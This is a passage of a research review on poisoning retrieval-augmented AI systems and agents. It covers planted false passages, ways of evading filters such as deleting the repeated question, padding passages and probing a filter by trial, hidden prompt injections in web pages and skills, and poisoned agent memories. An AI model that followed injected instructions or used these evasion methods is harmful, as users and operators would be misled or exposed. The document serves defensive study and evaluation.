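where ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ are the lengths of the two embeddings and θ is the angle between them. Cosine similarity uses only the angle. The dot product also rises with the length of the passage's embedding, so an attacker who knows the retriever can design a text with a long embedding that scores highly without matching the question's meaning so closely. Switching to cosine similarity is an inexpensive precaution, but it does not stop PoisonedRAG, which worked equally well with either measure.

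*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these attacks from ones in which an attacker trains the trigger into the retriever or the language model. An operator can't remove a trained trigger by cleaning the collection.

### Systems that re-rank passages

Many commercial systems re-sort the retriever's results with a second model, called a re-ranker. The retriever embeds the question and each passage separately, then compares the embeddings, whereas the re-ranker processes the question and a passage together. The re-ranker can therefore detect when a passage repeats the question but otherwise fits it badly.

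Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, trained a re-ranker on 1,000 examples that contained no attacks. They also attached the user's question to every candidate passage, so that texts already containing it gained no advantage. On the first collection, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 72.6% to 34.8%, and the simpler version of CorruptRAG fell from 85.8% to 3.0%. The success rate of false paragraphs that had never relied on repeating the question fell less, from 37.0% to 27.6%.

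Yang and colleagues then designed an attack for such systems. It succeeded on 72.2% of questions with five added texts and 58.6% with one. On the web collection, the rates were 53.0% and 31.6%. The attack changes about 1% of a text's characters to raise the score the re-ranker gives it. This step requires a copy of the re-ranker, but many are public. Without this step, the attack still succeeded on 63.0% of questions from the first collection with five added texts.

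Re-ranking defeats some older attacks but does not stop one designed to get past it. The exact rates may differ in commercial products, because Yang and colleagues used language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the system tested on the first collection answered only 37% of questions correctly without an attack.

### How much honest text competes

In the first collection, the system usually retrieved only one passage that supported the correct answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues added 5 or 30 more correct texts per question and repeated the attacks.

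| Attack | Original collection | 5 correct texts added per question | 30 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG, simpler version | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, version rewritten by a language model | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| JamOracle, which causes refusals | 87% | 5% | 4% |
| AgentPoison, which causes refusals after a trigger | 99% | 5% | 3% |

Adding five accurate texts for each of 100 questions stopped most of the attacks, even though the collection held 2.7 million texts and only 500 were added. Accurate text influences a model's answer as strongly as false text does when it closely matches the question.

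This protection would be weaker in an ordinary store than in the benchmark. GPT-4o-mini wrote the benchmark's correct texts, and the researchers put the target question at the start of each one to make it easier to retrieve. Real documents seldom begin with the exact question a user will ask. In a separate test by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, both versions of CorruptRAG still succeeded about 80% of the time after the team added correct texts, while PoisonedRAG's success rate fell to 14%.

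A company's document collection may be especially vulnerable to false texts, because good record-keeping means stating each rule once, in one current document. If someone adds a false text about a rule, only that document contradicts it. The facts in a typical encyclopedia article appear in many other places, so more texts would contradict a false claim about them.

All ten language models in the benchmark were vulnerable, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet resisted attacks noticeably better than the rest. Attacks worked less well in longer conversations, because the system rewrote the user's question before searching, so the added texts matched it less closely. A design called FLARE, which searches only when the model's confidence in its answer is low, was also hard to attack, but skipping searches means it will miss genuine corrections too. None of the seven defences gave reliable protection without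 making the system less useful.

### Who can add text to a real store?

In all these experiments, the attacker can already add text. Lu and colleagues explicitly leave open whether any real system would allow this.

Who can add text depends on which sources the operator has connected. If a chatbot searches only a staff handbook that three people can edit, an attacker needs access to one of their accounts or help from one of them. If it also searches customer emails, support tickets and a shared drive, anyone who can email the company can add a document. An operator may still think of both as the company's own closed collection.

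Anyone can try to add false text to Wikipedia. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of its documents. Volunteers often remove false edits quickly, but an operator who copies the site before a false edit is removed will keep it until the next copy.

An outsider also has little control over how the system stores the text. In the experiments, each added text became a passage exactly as the researchers wrote it. A real system may split a text in the middle of the false claim or combine the text with unrelated material, although it would often leave a 30-word text intact.

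### Does the attacker know the question?

Most of these attacks use the exact wording of the target question, which a real attacker would have to guess, but a close guess is often enough. When Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions after the attack, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell only from 97% to 87% on the first collection and from 91% to 79% on the web collection. People also ask many predictable questions, such as who runs a company or whether a product is safe.

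Researchers are increasingly trying to change the answers to questions they have not specified in advance. Xu and colleagues classify 31 of 64 attack papers as having such broad targets, though some of these aim to extract private records rather than change answers. One approach collects a sample of likely questions and designs a few texts that rank highly for many of them. Tran and colleagues point out that its success depends on how well the sample represents what users ask.

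Nearly all the success rates in these studies are for questions with one short answer, because those are easy to score. These rates provide little evidence about requests for advice, where a false document might only shift the emphasis of a long reply. Such a shift would be harder to measure and harder for the user to notice.

### Do newer models resist?

Published evidence gives little reason to expect general progress in language models to solve the problem. When GPT-4.1 wrote the false texts in the benchmark, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded on 84% of questions against GPT-4.1 and 81% against the older GPT-4. The attack succeeded less often against Claude, which shows that models can differ but does not show that newer models are always safer.

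Greater reasoning ability can help an attacker. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a false claim between two documents, neither of which states it. A model that combines them infers the false claim. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, and larger models, which are usually better at reasoning, were more vulnerable than smaller ones.

Many of the other tests used small or old models, so their rates may not apply to the leading systems of late 2026. A strong model might detect that a film's cast list contradicts its training data, but it can't check a company's refund policy this way because the document store is its only source. The experiments used public facts from Wikipedia and the web, so they may understate the risk for private facts that are absent from any model's training data.

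### How does this differ from poisoning training data?

Someone who poisons training data tries to change the model's weights. The false text must get into the developer's training set and then influence the finished model enough to matter. Zou and colleagues note that this is difficult when the model or retriever comes from a large technology company. Retrieval poisoning bypasses the developer, because the attacker only has to get text into a collection that somebody else has connected to the model.

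The attack is also cheap. In the PoisonedRAG experiment, GPT-4 needed about one to three attempts to produce each text. Zhang, Xin and colleagues estimated that running the attack on one question set would cost around $10 with GPT-4o-mini and $390 with GPT-4, or roughly ten cents to four dollars per question. But the cost and the risk of discovery grow with the number of questions. Changing the answers to 10,000 unrelated questions with five texts each would take 50,000 additions, which an operator ought to notice.

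An added text can affect answers as soon as the system indexes it, possibly within minutes. Poisoned training data has no effect until a developer trains a model on it, but the fault may then appear in every product built on that model. A poisoned collection affects only the systems that search it or copy from it.

The greatest difference between false text in a collection and false text in training data is how hard it is to remove. An operator can delete the text from a collection, while a developer may have to retrain a model to remove its influence. The operator must first find the text, which may look like any other document, and deleting it does not correct answers that people have already acted on. If the chatbot has saved its false answers as new documents, the operator must find and delete those as well.

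## How well do defences against poisoned text work?

Published defences usually stop most of the attacks their developers test. But many of those tests are too easy, and the defences often perform much worse when an attacker changes the false text slightly.

An operator can defend against poisoned text at four points: before storing a text, during the search, after the search but before the language model reads the results, and while the model writes its answer. A filter's miss rate is the share of poisoned passages it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of unpoisoned passages it removes.

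### Before storage

Screening a text before storing it adds no delay for users, and the operator has to do it only once. But at that point nobody knows which questions the text will be retrieved for, so the filter cannot compare the text with those questions.

The simplest check rejects copies of texts already in the collection. It works poorly against PoisonedRAG, which adds five differently worded texts per question. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that a duplicate check missed 68% of these texts, and 99% after they deleted the repeated question from the start of each.

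Directional Relative Shift (DRS) looks for unusual embeddings instead. It finds directions in which the embeddings of a sample of honest documents barely vary, then flags any document whose embedding departs from theirs in those directions. For example, if all the honest embeddings lay close to a straight line, DRS would flag a text whose embedding was well off the line, even if it was close to the question's. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests on general-knowledge questions, DRS missed 85% of poisoned passages and flagged 15% of honest ones.

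They first reported a different result by mistake, because they had fitted DRS to 199 documents, fewer than the 384 numbers in each embedding. DRS then blocked 98% of the honest passages in the same collection. An operator with a small sample of trusted documents could easily make the same error.

Xu and colleagues found that 42 of 64 attack papers target the collection before retrieval, but only four of 56 defence papers focus on that stage. Two of those four record where documents came from, and the other two trace a false answer back to its source afterwards, so none of them mainly screens the text itself. Tran and colleagues also mention stripping hidden instructions out of web pages as a precaution.

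### At retrieval

RAGuard, a filter by Cheng and colleagues, retrieves more passages than the language model needs and discards the suspicious ones. It uses a small language model to check whether one half of a passage is much less predictable than the other, and it also checks whether the passage is unusually similar to the question. The developers set the thresholds so that the filter should discard at most about 10% of unpoisoned passages.

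A passage that opens with the user's exact question is likely to fail these checks. RAGuard is therefore effective against the original form of PoisonedRAG, where RAGuard missed 19% of the poisoned passages.

### Between retrieval and generation

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that removes passages that support a different answer from the majority. A separate model reads the question alone, then the question with each passage. The filter records how each passage changes the model's internal numbers and subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic. The changes that remain should be similar for passages that support the same answer.

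The filter then finds the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the passages. A few extreme passages cannot move this point far. The filter discards passages that lie far from the median or from their nearest neighbours, and sends at most half of the retrieved passages to the language model.

Quan and colleagues proved that the language model receives no poisoned passages under these conditions:

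- Fewer than half of the retrieved passages are poisoned.
- The honest passages lie close together.
- Every poisoned passage lies far from every honest one, and the gap is large compared with the spread of the honest passages.

These conditions are demanding. If k passages include k′ poisoned ones, and Δ is the distance between the two least similar honest passages, the centre of the honest passages must lie farther from zero than

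kΔ / (k − 2k′)

With one poisoned passage in ten, this is 1.25Δ. But the filter has already subtracted the average of all ten passages, so the centre of the nine honest ones is a ninth as far from zero as the poisoned one. The poisoned passage must therefore lie more than 11Δ from zero. Honest pages by different writers probably rarely agree that closely, so the experiments are better evidence for the filter than the theorem is.

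In those experiments, one of the ten retrieved passages was poisoned. The filter reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate from 32%–61% of questions to 3%–11%, depending on the question set and the language model. When four or more of the ten passages were poisoned, the system gave the attacker's answer more often than the correct one, and PoisonedRAG normally adds five.

### During generation

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a method that has the language model answer the question from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers. A poisoned passage can corrupt the answer drawn from it but cannot affect how the model reads the other passages.

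For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a vote among the passages it retrieves. If three of ten passages are poisoned, the attacker does best by giving all three votes to the wrong answer with the most votes from the other seven.

| Answers from the seven honest passages | Final vote | Is the correct answer guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 correct | 7 to 3 | Yes |
| 4 correct, 3 "I don't know" | 4 to 3 | Yes |
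| 3 correct, 4 "I don't know" | 3 to 3 | No |
| 4 correct, 1 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | 4 to 4 | No |

The correct answer wins the vote if its lead among the clean passages is larger than the number of poisoned passages. If all ten retrieved passages are poisoned, the attacker controls every vote, so no way of counting them can recover the correct answer.

Voting is harder with free text, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest is the highest" are different strings. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. It then asks the model to answer using only the frequent keywords. In the main short-answer tests, if all ten passages yield an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two of those answers to be kept, so one poisoned passage cannot introduce "Fuji" by itself.

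Xiang and colleagues calculated the share of questions the method is certain to answer correctly when one passage in ten is poisoned, whatever the attacker writes in that passage and even if the attacker knows every detail of the system. The share was 69% to 71% for multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% for short-answer questions. With five poisoned passages in ten, it was zero.

The calculation requires the correct answer and a set of passages known not to be poisoned. An operator has neither for a live question, so the guarantee applies only to a set of test questions and not to any particular answer a user receives.

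The guarantee is also more useful for collections that state each fact in many places. Xiang and colleagues retrieved their passages with Google Search, where many pages repeat the same fact. If a company's collection states each rule only once, the correct answer gets one vote, and one poisoned passage is enough to create a tie.

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) offers another guarantee. It looks for a large group of documents that don't contradict each other, giving priority to more reliable sources. The exact search is slow for large sets, so a faster version works on samples. The guarantee assumes that poisoned documents are a limited minority. When Kumar and Sahaym tested their own version of the consistency check on general-knowledge questions, it missed 94% of poisoned passages and removed 46% of honest ones. They used five poisoned passages per question, which may have formed the largest consistent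 group.

In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues propose another method with a guarantee, and warn that existing defences are unreliable when the language model knows little about the subject.

### Do filters detect false content?

Kumar and Sahaym suspected that filters were detecting the question that opens every PoisonedRAG passage rather than the false claim. They tested ten defences, including three versions of their own filter, on general, medical, financial and legal collections of 21,000 to 34,000 documents.

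The most direct test used PoisonedRAG's passages with only the opening question deleted. The search still retrieved 93% of the shortened passages. RAGuard's miss rate rose from 19.1% to 76.3%, while its false-positive rate stayed at about 6%.

A crude rule that looked only for the question's wording did better than RAGuard on the original poisoned passages. It caught all of them and removed 2.5% of honest passages. After that wording was deleted from the poisoned passages, the rule missed 88% of them.

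Length can also reveal poisoned passages. In the medical collection, they were all shorter than almost every genuine document, so a filter could find them by counting words. Kumar and Sahaym padded them to normal length with shuffled words from real documents, which added no meaning. TrustRAG is a defence that removes clusters of similar passages. With the padding, the miss rate of its first stage rose from zero to 83%.

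TrustRAG coped much better when the opening question was deleted from the poisoned texts, because PoisonedRAG's five texts still resembled each other. An attack that adds only one text would not leave this clue. In a test with TrustRAG's own code and five retrieved passages per question, it removed 99% of the poisoned passages that still had their opening question. But poisoned passages had filled most or all of the five places, so for 84 of the 100 questions the language model was left with no passages at all, which blocked the false answers but did not recover the true ones.

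Kumar and Sahaym then examined 21 published evaluations of defences. Eight used poisoned text that contained the question, and five used text with another giveaway, such as repeated sentences or unusual length. In one of those five, every clean passage had exactly 100 words and the poisoned ones had 119 to 162. Two evaluations used neither, and the other six did not publish enough detail to tell. Twelve of the 21 gave no false-positive rate at the setting they used, so readers cannot tell how many clean documents those filters removed.

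Kumar and Sahaym's results come from 40 test questions per collection and a single retriever. They wrote the poisoned text for three of the four collections themselves. They also rebuilt most of the defences from published descriptions, including RAGuard, so the original RAGuard filter might score somewhat differently. They proposed predicting how easy a test is from two figures, the share of poisoned texts that contain the question and the share that are of normal length. These figures correctly predicted which collections would be easy, but gave the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence. The deletion test is the most reliable result because it changed one feature of the attackers' own text and nothing else.

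### Why a good ranking score can hide a useless threshold

One common measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen unpoisoned one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. AUROC does not depend on the threshold at which the operator removes a passage.

Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and an attacker edits two poisoned passages.

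| Passage | Suspicion score before the edit | Suspicion score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Honest A | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Honest B | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Poisoned A | 0.97 | 0.10 |
| Poisoned B | 0.99 | 0.20 |

After the edit, both poisoned passages still rank above both honest ones, so AUROC remains 1. But the filter now removes neither poisoned passage, whereas it removed both before the edit.

After Kumar and Sahaym padded the poisoned passages in the medical collection with shuffled words, their own filter still had an AUROC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of those passages at its normal threshold. At a threshold that removed 5% of unpoisoned passages, it would have missed 32%.

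An operator can sometimes repair such a filter by setting the threshold from the scores of known honest documents. In a similar test with padding made of real sentences, this reduced the miss rate from 98% to 75% and removed about 1.5% more of the honest passages. When the researchers deleted the question and corrected the length, AUROC fell to 0.503 and no threshold could help. That edit also weakened the attack, since the search retrieved only 18% of the resulting passages.

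### When the attacker adapts

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combined three filters. The first groups similar passages and keeps the largest group. The second discards passages whose opening words closely match the question. The third uses a language model to check whether each passage contradicts the model's existing knowledge.

On general-knowledge questions, the first two filters cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 67% to 3%. When the attacker reworded the opening question, the attack succeeded 32% of the time against both filters and 45% of the time against an undefended system. Most of the protection had come from matching the original wording. Rewording had almost no downside for the attacker, because nearly all the changed passages were still retrieved.

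Adding the third filter reduced the attack's success rate from 32% to 15% and raised the share of correct answers from 43% to 61%. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question. The filter relies on what its model learned in training, so on ten questions about later events it reached no judgement and kept every passage. It would probably do the same on questions about a company's refund policy.

Quan and colleagues tested attackers who knew how RAGSentinel works but had no access to the separate model it uses. On one question set, the attack success rate rose only from 8% to 11%. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own filter against an attacker with more help, who could submit each document up to 500 times, with small changes, and learn each time whether the filter had accepted it. This attacker got 97.7% of the documents past the filter.

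These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts false answers and the second accepted documents. Still, they suggest secrecy partly explains the better result. Someone who can edit a company's wiki and question its chatbot may be able to get similar feedback by checking whether each edit changes the answer.

Xu and colleagues found that few defences had been tested against attackers who knew about them, and that there was no shared system for testing defences against the same attacks. RobustRAG's guarantee is unusual because it covers an attacker who knows everything about the defence. It holds only up to a fixed number of poisoned passages.

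### What filtering costs

Quan and colleagues compared several defences on questions that require facts from two documents, with one poisoned passage among the ten retrieved. The accuracy figures are for Mistral-7B, a small language model.

| Defence | Correct answers without an attack | PoisonedRAG success rate | Average seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 60% | 0.49 |
| RobustRAG | 57% | 30% | 3.62 |
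| TrustRAG | 68% | 17% | 2.60 |
| RAGSentinel | 68% | 9% | 1.16 |

RobustRAG is poorly suited to these questions because it processes each passage separately, and neither document contains the whole answer. It also lowered the quality of longer texts. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, short biographies written by Mistral-7B scored 78 out of 100 without the defence and 63 to 71 with it.

A defence's effect on accuracy depends on the model and the settings. With the Llama 3.1 model, RAGSentinel reduced correct answers on the two-document questions from 76% to 61%. With Mistral-7B on a set of web-search questions, it caused no loss. Bin Munir and colleagues found that RobustRAG answered 5% of two-document questions correctly under attack in one configuration and 67% in another. The second figure comes from 30 questions, and the researchers could not fully explain the difference. Developers can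 make a rival defence look poor by choosing bad settings for it, even unintentionally.

A filter with a low false-positive rate can still remove legitimate passages for many questions. Suppose a filter removes 5% of legitimate passages and the system retrieves ten legitimate passages per question. If the errors are independent, the filter removes at least one of them for 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of questions. This often does no harm when several passages contain the answer, but it matters when only one does.

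Poisoned passages are also rarer in real use than in tests. If one retrieved passage in 10,000 is poisoned, the same filter removes about 500 clean passages for every poisoned one it could catch. Staff who review the removed passages would soon expect each one to be a false alarm.

Filters that favour the majority view may also remove a genuine update because it disagrees with several outdated pages. Kumar and Sahaym did not test whether filters can distinguish poisoned text from legitimate corrections, which operators need to know before they turn a filter on.

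### What an operator can claim after testing

None of these tests supports a claim as broad as "Our filter detects 99% of poisoned documents". An operator should name the attack, the number of poisoned passages per question and the threshold, and give both error rates. For example, an operator might report that, with one poisoned passage in ten and no repeated question, the filter missed 12% of poisoned passages and removed 3% of clean ones. The operator should also state what the attacker knew and how many correct answers the system lost.

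Kumar and Sahaym recommend removing at least two giveaways separately, such as the repeated question and the unusual length, because either one can hide a filter's dependence on the other. Testers should also check that the edited text is still retrieved and still contains the false claim. Otherwise the filter may have missed a passage that could never have changed an answer.

Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If an attack fails on all 100 independent test questions, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 40 questions, it could be as high as about 7%. Both figures assume that the test questions resemble the ones real attackers would choose.

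An operator should not extend such a claim to attacks on a whole topic. Xu and colleagues found only two defence papers that addressed attacks on questions or records not fixed in advance, and both aimed to protect private information, not the accuracy of answers. The operator should also retest the claim after changing the retriever or adding a different kind of document, because a threshold fitted to short help pages may remove far too many long contracts.

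## What changes when an agent draws on the open web, tool directories or its own memory?

Defences for document stores depend on the operator being able to inspect the collection and delete bad passages. But an agent often reads material its operator has never seen, such as web pages, tools published by strangers, and notes the agent saved weeks earlier.

### Why nobody can curate the open web

Anyone can publish on the web, including on many of the sites that chatbots cite most. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) put the same 120 questions to ten services that answer from web searches, including ChatGPT, Perplexity and the Chinese chatbot Doubao. On average, about eight of each service's ten most cited sites let ordinary users post. The researchers also tested 22 publishing sites, and on 18 of them posts went through review within minutes or with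 no visible delay.

A search engine's ranking determines which of these pages an agent reads. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 invented, harmless false claims on subjects with little reliable coverage, such as that small aircraft at an air show are always red. The researchers published one page for each claim, then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about it. Pages on a long-established website turned up in 56% of answers, nearly always as a cited source. The rate was 29% for pages on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google, and zero for those on new sites they had not submitted.

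Ranking can also favour a company's own sites. Doubao took 26% of its citations from sites linked to its owner, ByteDance, more than 13 times the share those sites received from the other services.

Search results change from day to day as well. Guerra and colleagues repeated their questions daily, and it took 25 days before every model's results matched the previous run's more than 80% of the time. Liu and colleagues deleted their test posts after 11 days, but Doubao kept citing deleted posts for the remaining four days of the test, perhaps from a stored copy. An agent may therefore keep using a false page after its author deletes it.

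### False information and hidden instructions

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel with a pool. One web page falsely lists a pool at a hotel that doesn't have one, and the misinformed agent books it. Another page contains hidden instructions for AI systems to send the user's emails to a stranger, and the agent sends them. The second case is an indirect prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads. It works because the model receives the user's request and the page's text in the same input, and nothing in that input reliably marks which instructions to follow.

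Tran and colleagues also distinguish retrieved text that misleads a model from text that carries instructions. The two call for different defences. An instruction is neither true nor false, so checking facts won't reveal it, and accurate pages may not outweigh it the way they can outweigh a false claim. A hidden instruction can't make an agent send email if the agent has no way to do so, but misleading text could still lead that agent to recommend the wrong hotel.

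False information can also cause harmful actions, even when it contains no instructions. If a page falsely says that a supplier has changed its bank account, an agent that pays invoices may send money to the wrong account.

### How often do chatbots repeat propaganda?

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. NewsGuard suggested that the network was flooding the web so that AI systems would absorb its claims.

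*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov et al., 2025) found much less repetition. The researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims, several times each, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. The Pravda citations came from narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. The researchers concluded that the main cause was probably data voids (subjects with little reliable material) rather than deliberate manipulation of the models.

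These explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can create a data void by inventing a story that nobody else has covered. Guerra and colleagues did this with their 56 claims.

Later studies also disagree. InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російские фейки* (2026) describes research by the think tank Demos, which analysed 3,000 answers from five models. About one answer in six supported or amplified claims from a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions, while 52% rebutted them. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) reports that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested, especially in answers to general questions about Ukraine. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time. Greene and Shapiro say earlier tests used too few questions and models.

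The choice of questions probably explains much of the disagreement. A question about a story that one organisation invented turns up few other sources, whereas a general question about the war turns up thousands of news reports. How often users encounter propaganda depends on how often they ask narrow questions like the first. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that AI companies publish aggregate data on how people use chatbots.

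Web access has made chatbots both more helpful and more likely to repeat falsehoods. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35% of the time in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Cybersecurity Help's *AI chatbots now twice as likely to spread false claims* notes that the share of prompts they refused to answer fell from 31% to zero over the same period. If every answer that didn't repeat a false claim was accurate, the share of accurate answers also rose, from 51% to 65%. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the trade-off to web access and fewer refusals. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports that 11 chatbots gave false answers a little over 28% of the time in January 2026. That round used only ten false claims, so it is weak evidence of improvement.

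### Tests with planted pages

Liu and colleagues published posts about an invented concept, an invented product and a familiar subject of debate, then questioned the ten services for a week. The table counts answers from the day each service first cited a post.

| Subject | Services that cited a post | Answers that cited one | Answers that repeated its planted details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 | 66 |
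| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 31 | 4 |
| Familiar debate | 3 of 10 | 16 | 3 |

The services gave about 335 answers on each subject over the week, and cited the planted posts in nearly 40% of answers about the invented concept but only about 5% of answers about the familiar debate. Existing coverage probably explains part of this difference, but it can't explain all of it, because nobody had written about the invented product either. The questions about the product asked for comparisons and buying advice, which may have led the services to pages about other products.

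In Guerra and colleagues' test, the planted pages appeared in 31% of 504 answers. Only 27% of the answers that cited or used one carried a warning about it. Sceptical questions produced more warnings than neutral ones, 41% against 16%, but they didn't clearly reduce how often the planted pages appeared. The researchers tested no well-covered subjects, so their results apply only to data voids.

An agent may encounter data voids more often than a person because it can run many specific searches during one task. If one search in 100 led to a planted page, an agent that ran 50 independent searches per task would reach at least one planted page in about 40% of its tasks.

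Companies already sell this kind of placement. Liu and colleagues paid one $14 to publicise a research topic they had made up. The company published 13 posts, and Doubao cited one within an hour. This single purchase shows that the method needs little money or skill, but not how often such services succeed.

### Tools and skills from public directories

An agent chooses a tool by reading its description. The system puts the names and descriptions of the available tools into the model's input, and the model picks a tool and writes the request that runs it. A malicious description can therefore influence the agent before it uses the tool.

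A skill is a package of written instructions, often with program code, that lets an agent do a new kind of task. A passage that gives the model orders is suspicious in a document store, but a skill consists largely of orders, so a reviewer has to judge whether those orders fit the skill's stated purpose.

Several groups audited ClawHub, a public directory of skills for the AI agent OpenClaw. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports the results of an audit by the security company Koi. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the security company Snyk did a similar audit (*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, 2026). *ClawdPwned* describes a third audit, which counted likely malicious skills.

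| Audit | Skills examined | Malicious skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | 49 | 1.9% |

One campaign accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills Koi found. Without it, the share of skills that were malicious would have been about 0.2%. These percentages depend heavily on how many copies one attacker uploads, and they don't measure the chance that a user installs a malicious skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues counted only skills they had confirmed by hand, and didn't have time to check everything their scanner flagged.

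Snyk's (2026) headline for its study reported 1,467 malicious payloads and prompt injection in 36% of skills. But in the technical report, the 1,467 are skills with security issues, which can include careless handling of passwords, and the scanner detected prompt injection in only 2.6% of ClawHub's skills.

The 76 confirmed skills did things like steal passwords, install malware or send private data to the attacker. All of them contained malicious code, and 91% also used prompt injection. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain that the injected text can lead an agent to accept code that a person would reject.

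A legitimate skill can also expose an agent to attack. Nearly 18% of ClawHub's skills fetched third-party material, such as web pages or social media posts, which could contain hidden instructions.

Another 2.9% relied on outside code or instructions that could change after a reviewer had approved the skill. The skill for Moltbook, a website for AI agents, told agents to check regularly for a new version and replace their saved instructions with it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warned that this would let the site's operator take control of all 1.5 million users' agents, but did not report that the operator had done so.

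ClawHub added automated screening after the audits in February 2026. Palo Alto Networks studied the directory from February to May and found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. OpenClaw banned the accounts responsible after Palo Alto Networks reported them.

### Notes that an agent saves for itself

Many agents save notes to remember a user's preferences or reuse earlier work. Suppose an agent reads the false page about the supplier's bank account and saves the new number. The page disappears the next day. A month later, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier, and the agent retrieves its note instead of searching the web. If the note doesn't record where the number came from, the agent may treat the number as something the user said.

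Without memory, a web page can affect only the task in which the agent reads it. If an agent with memory saves a bad note from the page, does 20 tasks a day and retrieves the note in 5% of them, the note affects about 30 tasks in a month.

AgentPoison, published in 2024, was an early attack on agents' memories, and it depended on a trigger in the user's request. According to Tran and colleagues, the attacker needs to know the internal workings of both the retriever and the language model. Adding accurate texts nearly stopped the attack in tests on document stores, but a personal memory would rarely contain several other notes on the same point.

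Xu and colleagues list two newer attacks, MINJA and MemoryGraft, which also plant records in an agent's memory that change its later plans or actions. A MINJA attacker needs no direct access to the memory and only talks to the agent as an ordinary user would. MemoryGraft plants false records of past successes for the agent to imitate.

Memory can also reinforce an agent's mistakes. Tran and colleagues describe an attack called BRRA, which puts documents based on a model's biased answers back into the collection that the model searches. An agent that saves its conclusions could create the same loop by accident, because it may later treat an earlier guess as evidence.

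No public audit of poisoned notes in real users' agents appears to exist, and privacy would make one difficult, but simulations are easier to run. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) gives agents private memories, conversations and a simulated web, then spreads 540 invented claims among them. The experiment continues after the source of the false claims withdraws, to test whether agents still believe them. Agents accepted false claims at similar rates whether their search matched words, compared embeddings or did both, so changing the search method would probably offer little protection.

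### Restricting what an agent may read

An operator can limit an agent to approved websites. This matters little for an agent that only checks train times, but a research assistant would lose many of its sources. In Liu and colleagues' data, the 20 most cited sites supplied 21% to 71% of citations, depending on the service, so approving only those sites would exclude roughly 30% to 80% of citations.

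Approving whole sites would also leave a large gap, because many of the most cited sites let the public post. The operator could exclude them, but the agent would then have much less to draw on for questions about personal experience or product faults.

Blocking particular sites leaves more useful material available, but the block has to apply to the AI system's own search. The EU blocked the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022. Reporters Without Borders found that most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned Russian outlets, according to The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026). A list of blocked addresses also misses copies of the same articles on other sites.

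Liu and colleagues suggest giving less weight to recent posts by the public, though they have not tested this. Doing so would make an agent worse at following breaking news, the category in which Guerra and colleagues' planted pages succeeded most often. A less disruptive option is to warn the user when only one source supports an answer. But many true statements about obscure subjects would also carry the warning, and users might learn to ignore it.

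### Reviewing and signing skills

A directory can review each skill before publishing it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend holding any skill with a critical alert until a person has checked it. Their scanner raised such alerts for 534 of 3,984 skills, so this rule would have delayed about 13% of the directory. It would have held about six other skills for each one the team confirmed as malicious, although some of those others may have been malicious too.

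The scanner's critical checks detected 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills and raised no alerts for 100 popular skills from another directory. The detection rate is probably overstated because the team found the malicious skills by checking ones the scanner had flagged. The test therefore excluded any that the scanner missed entirely.

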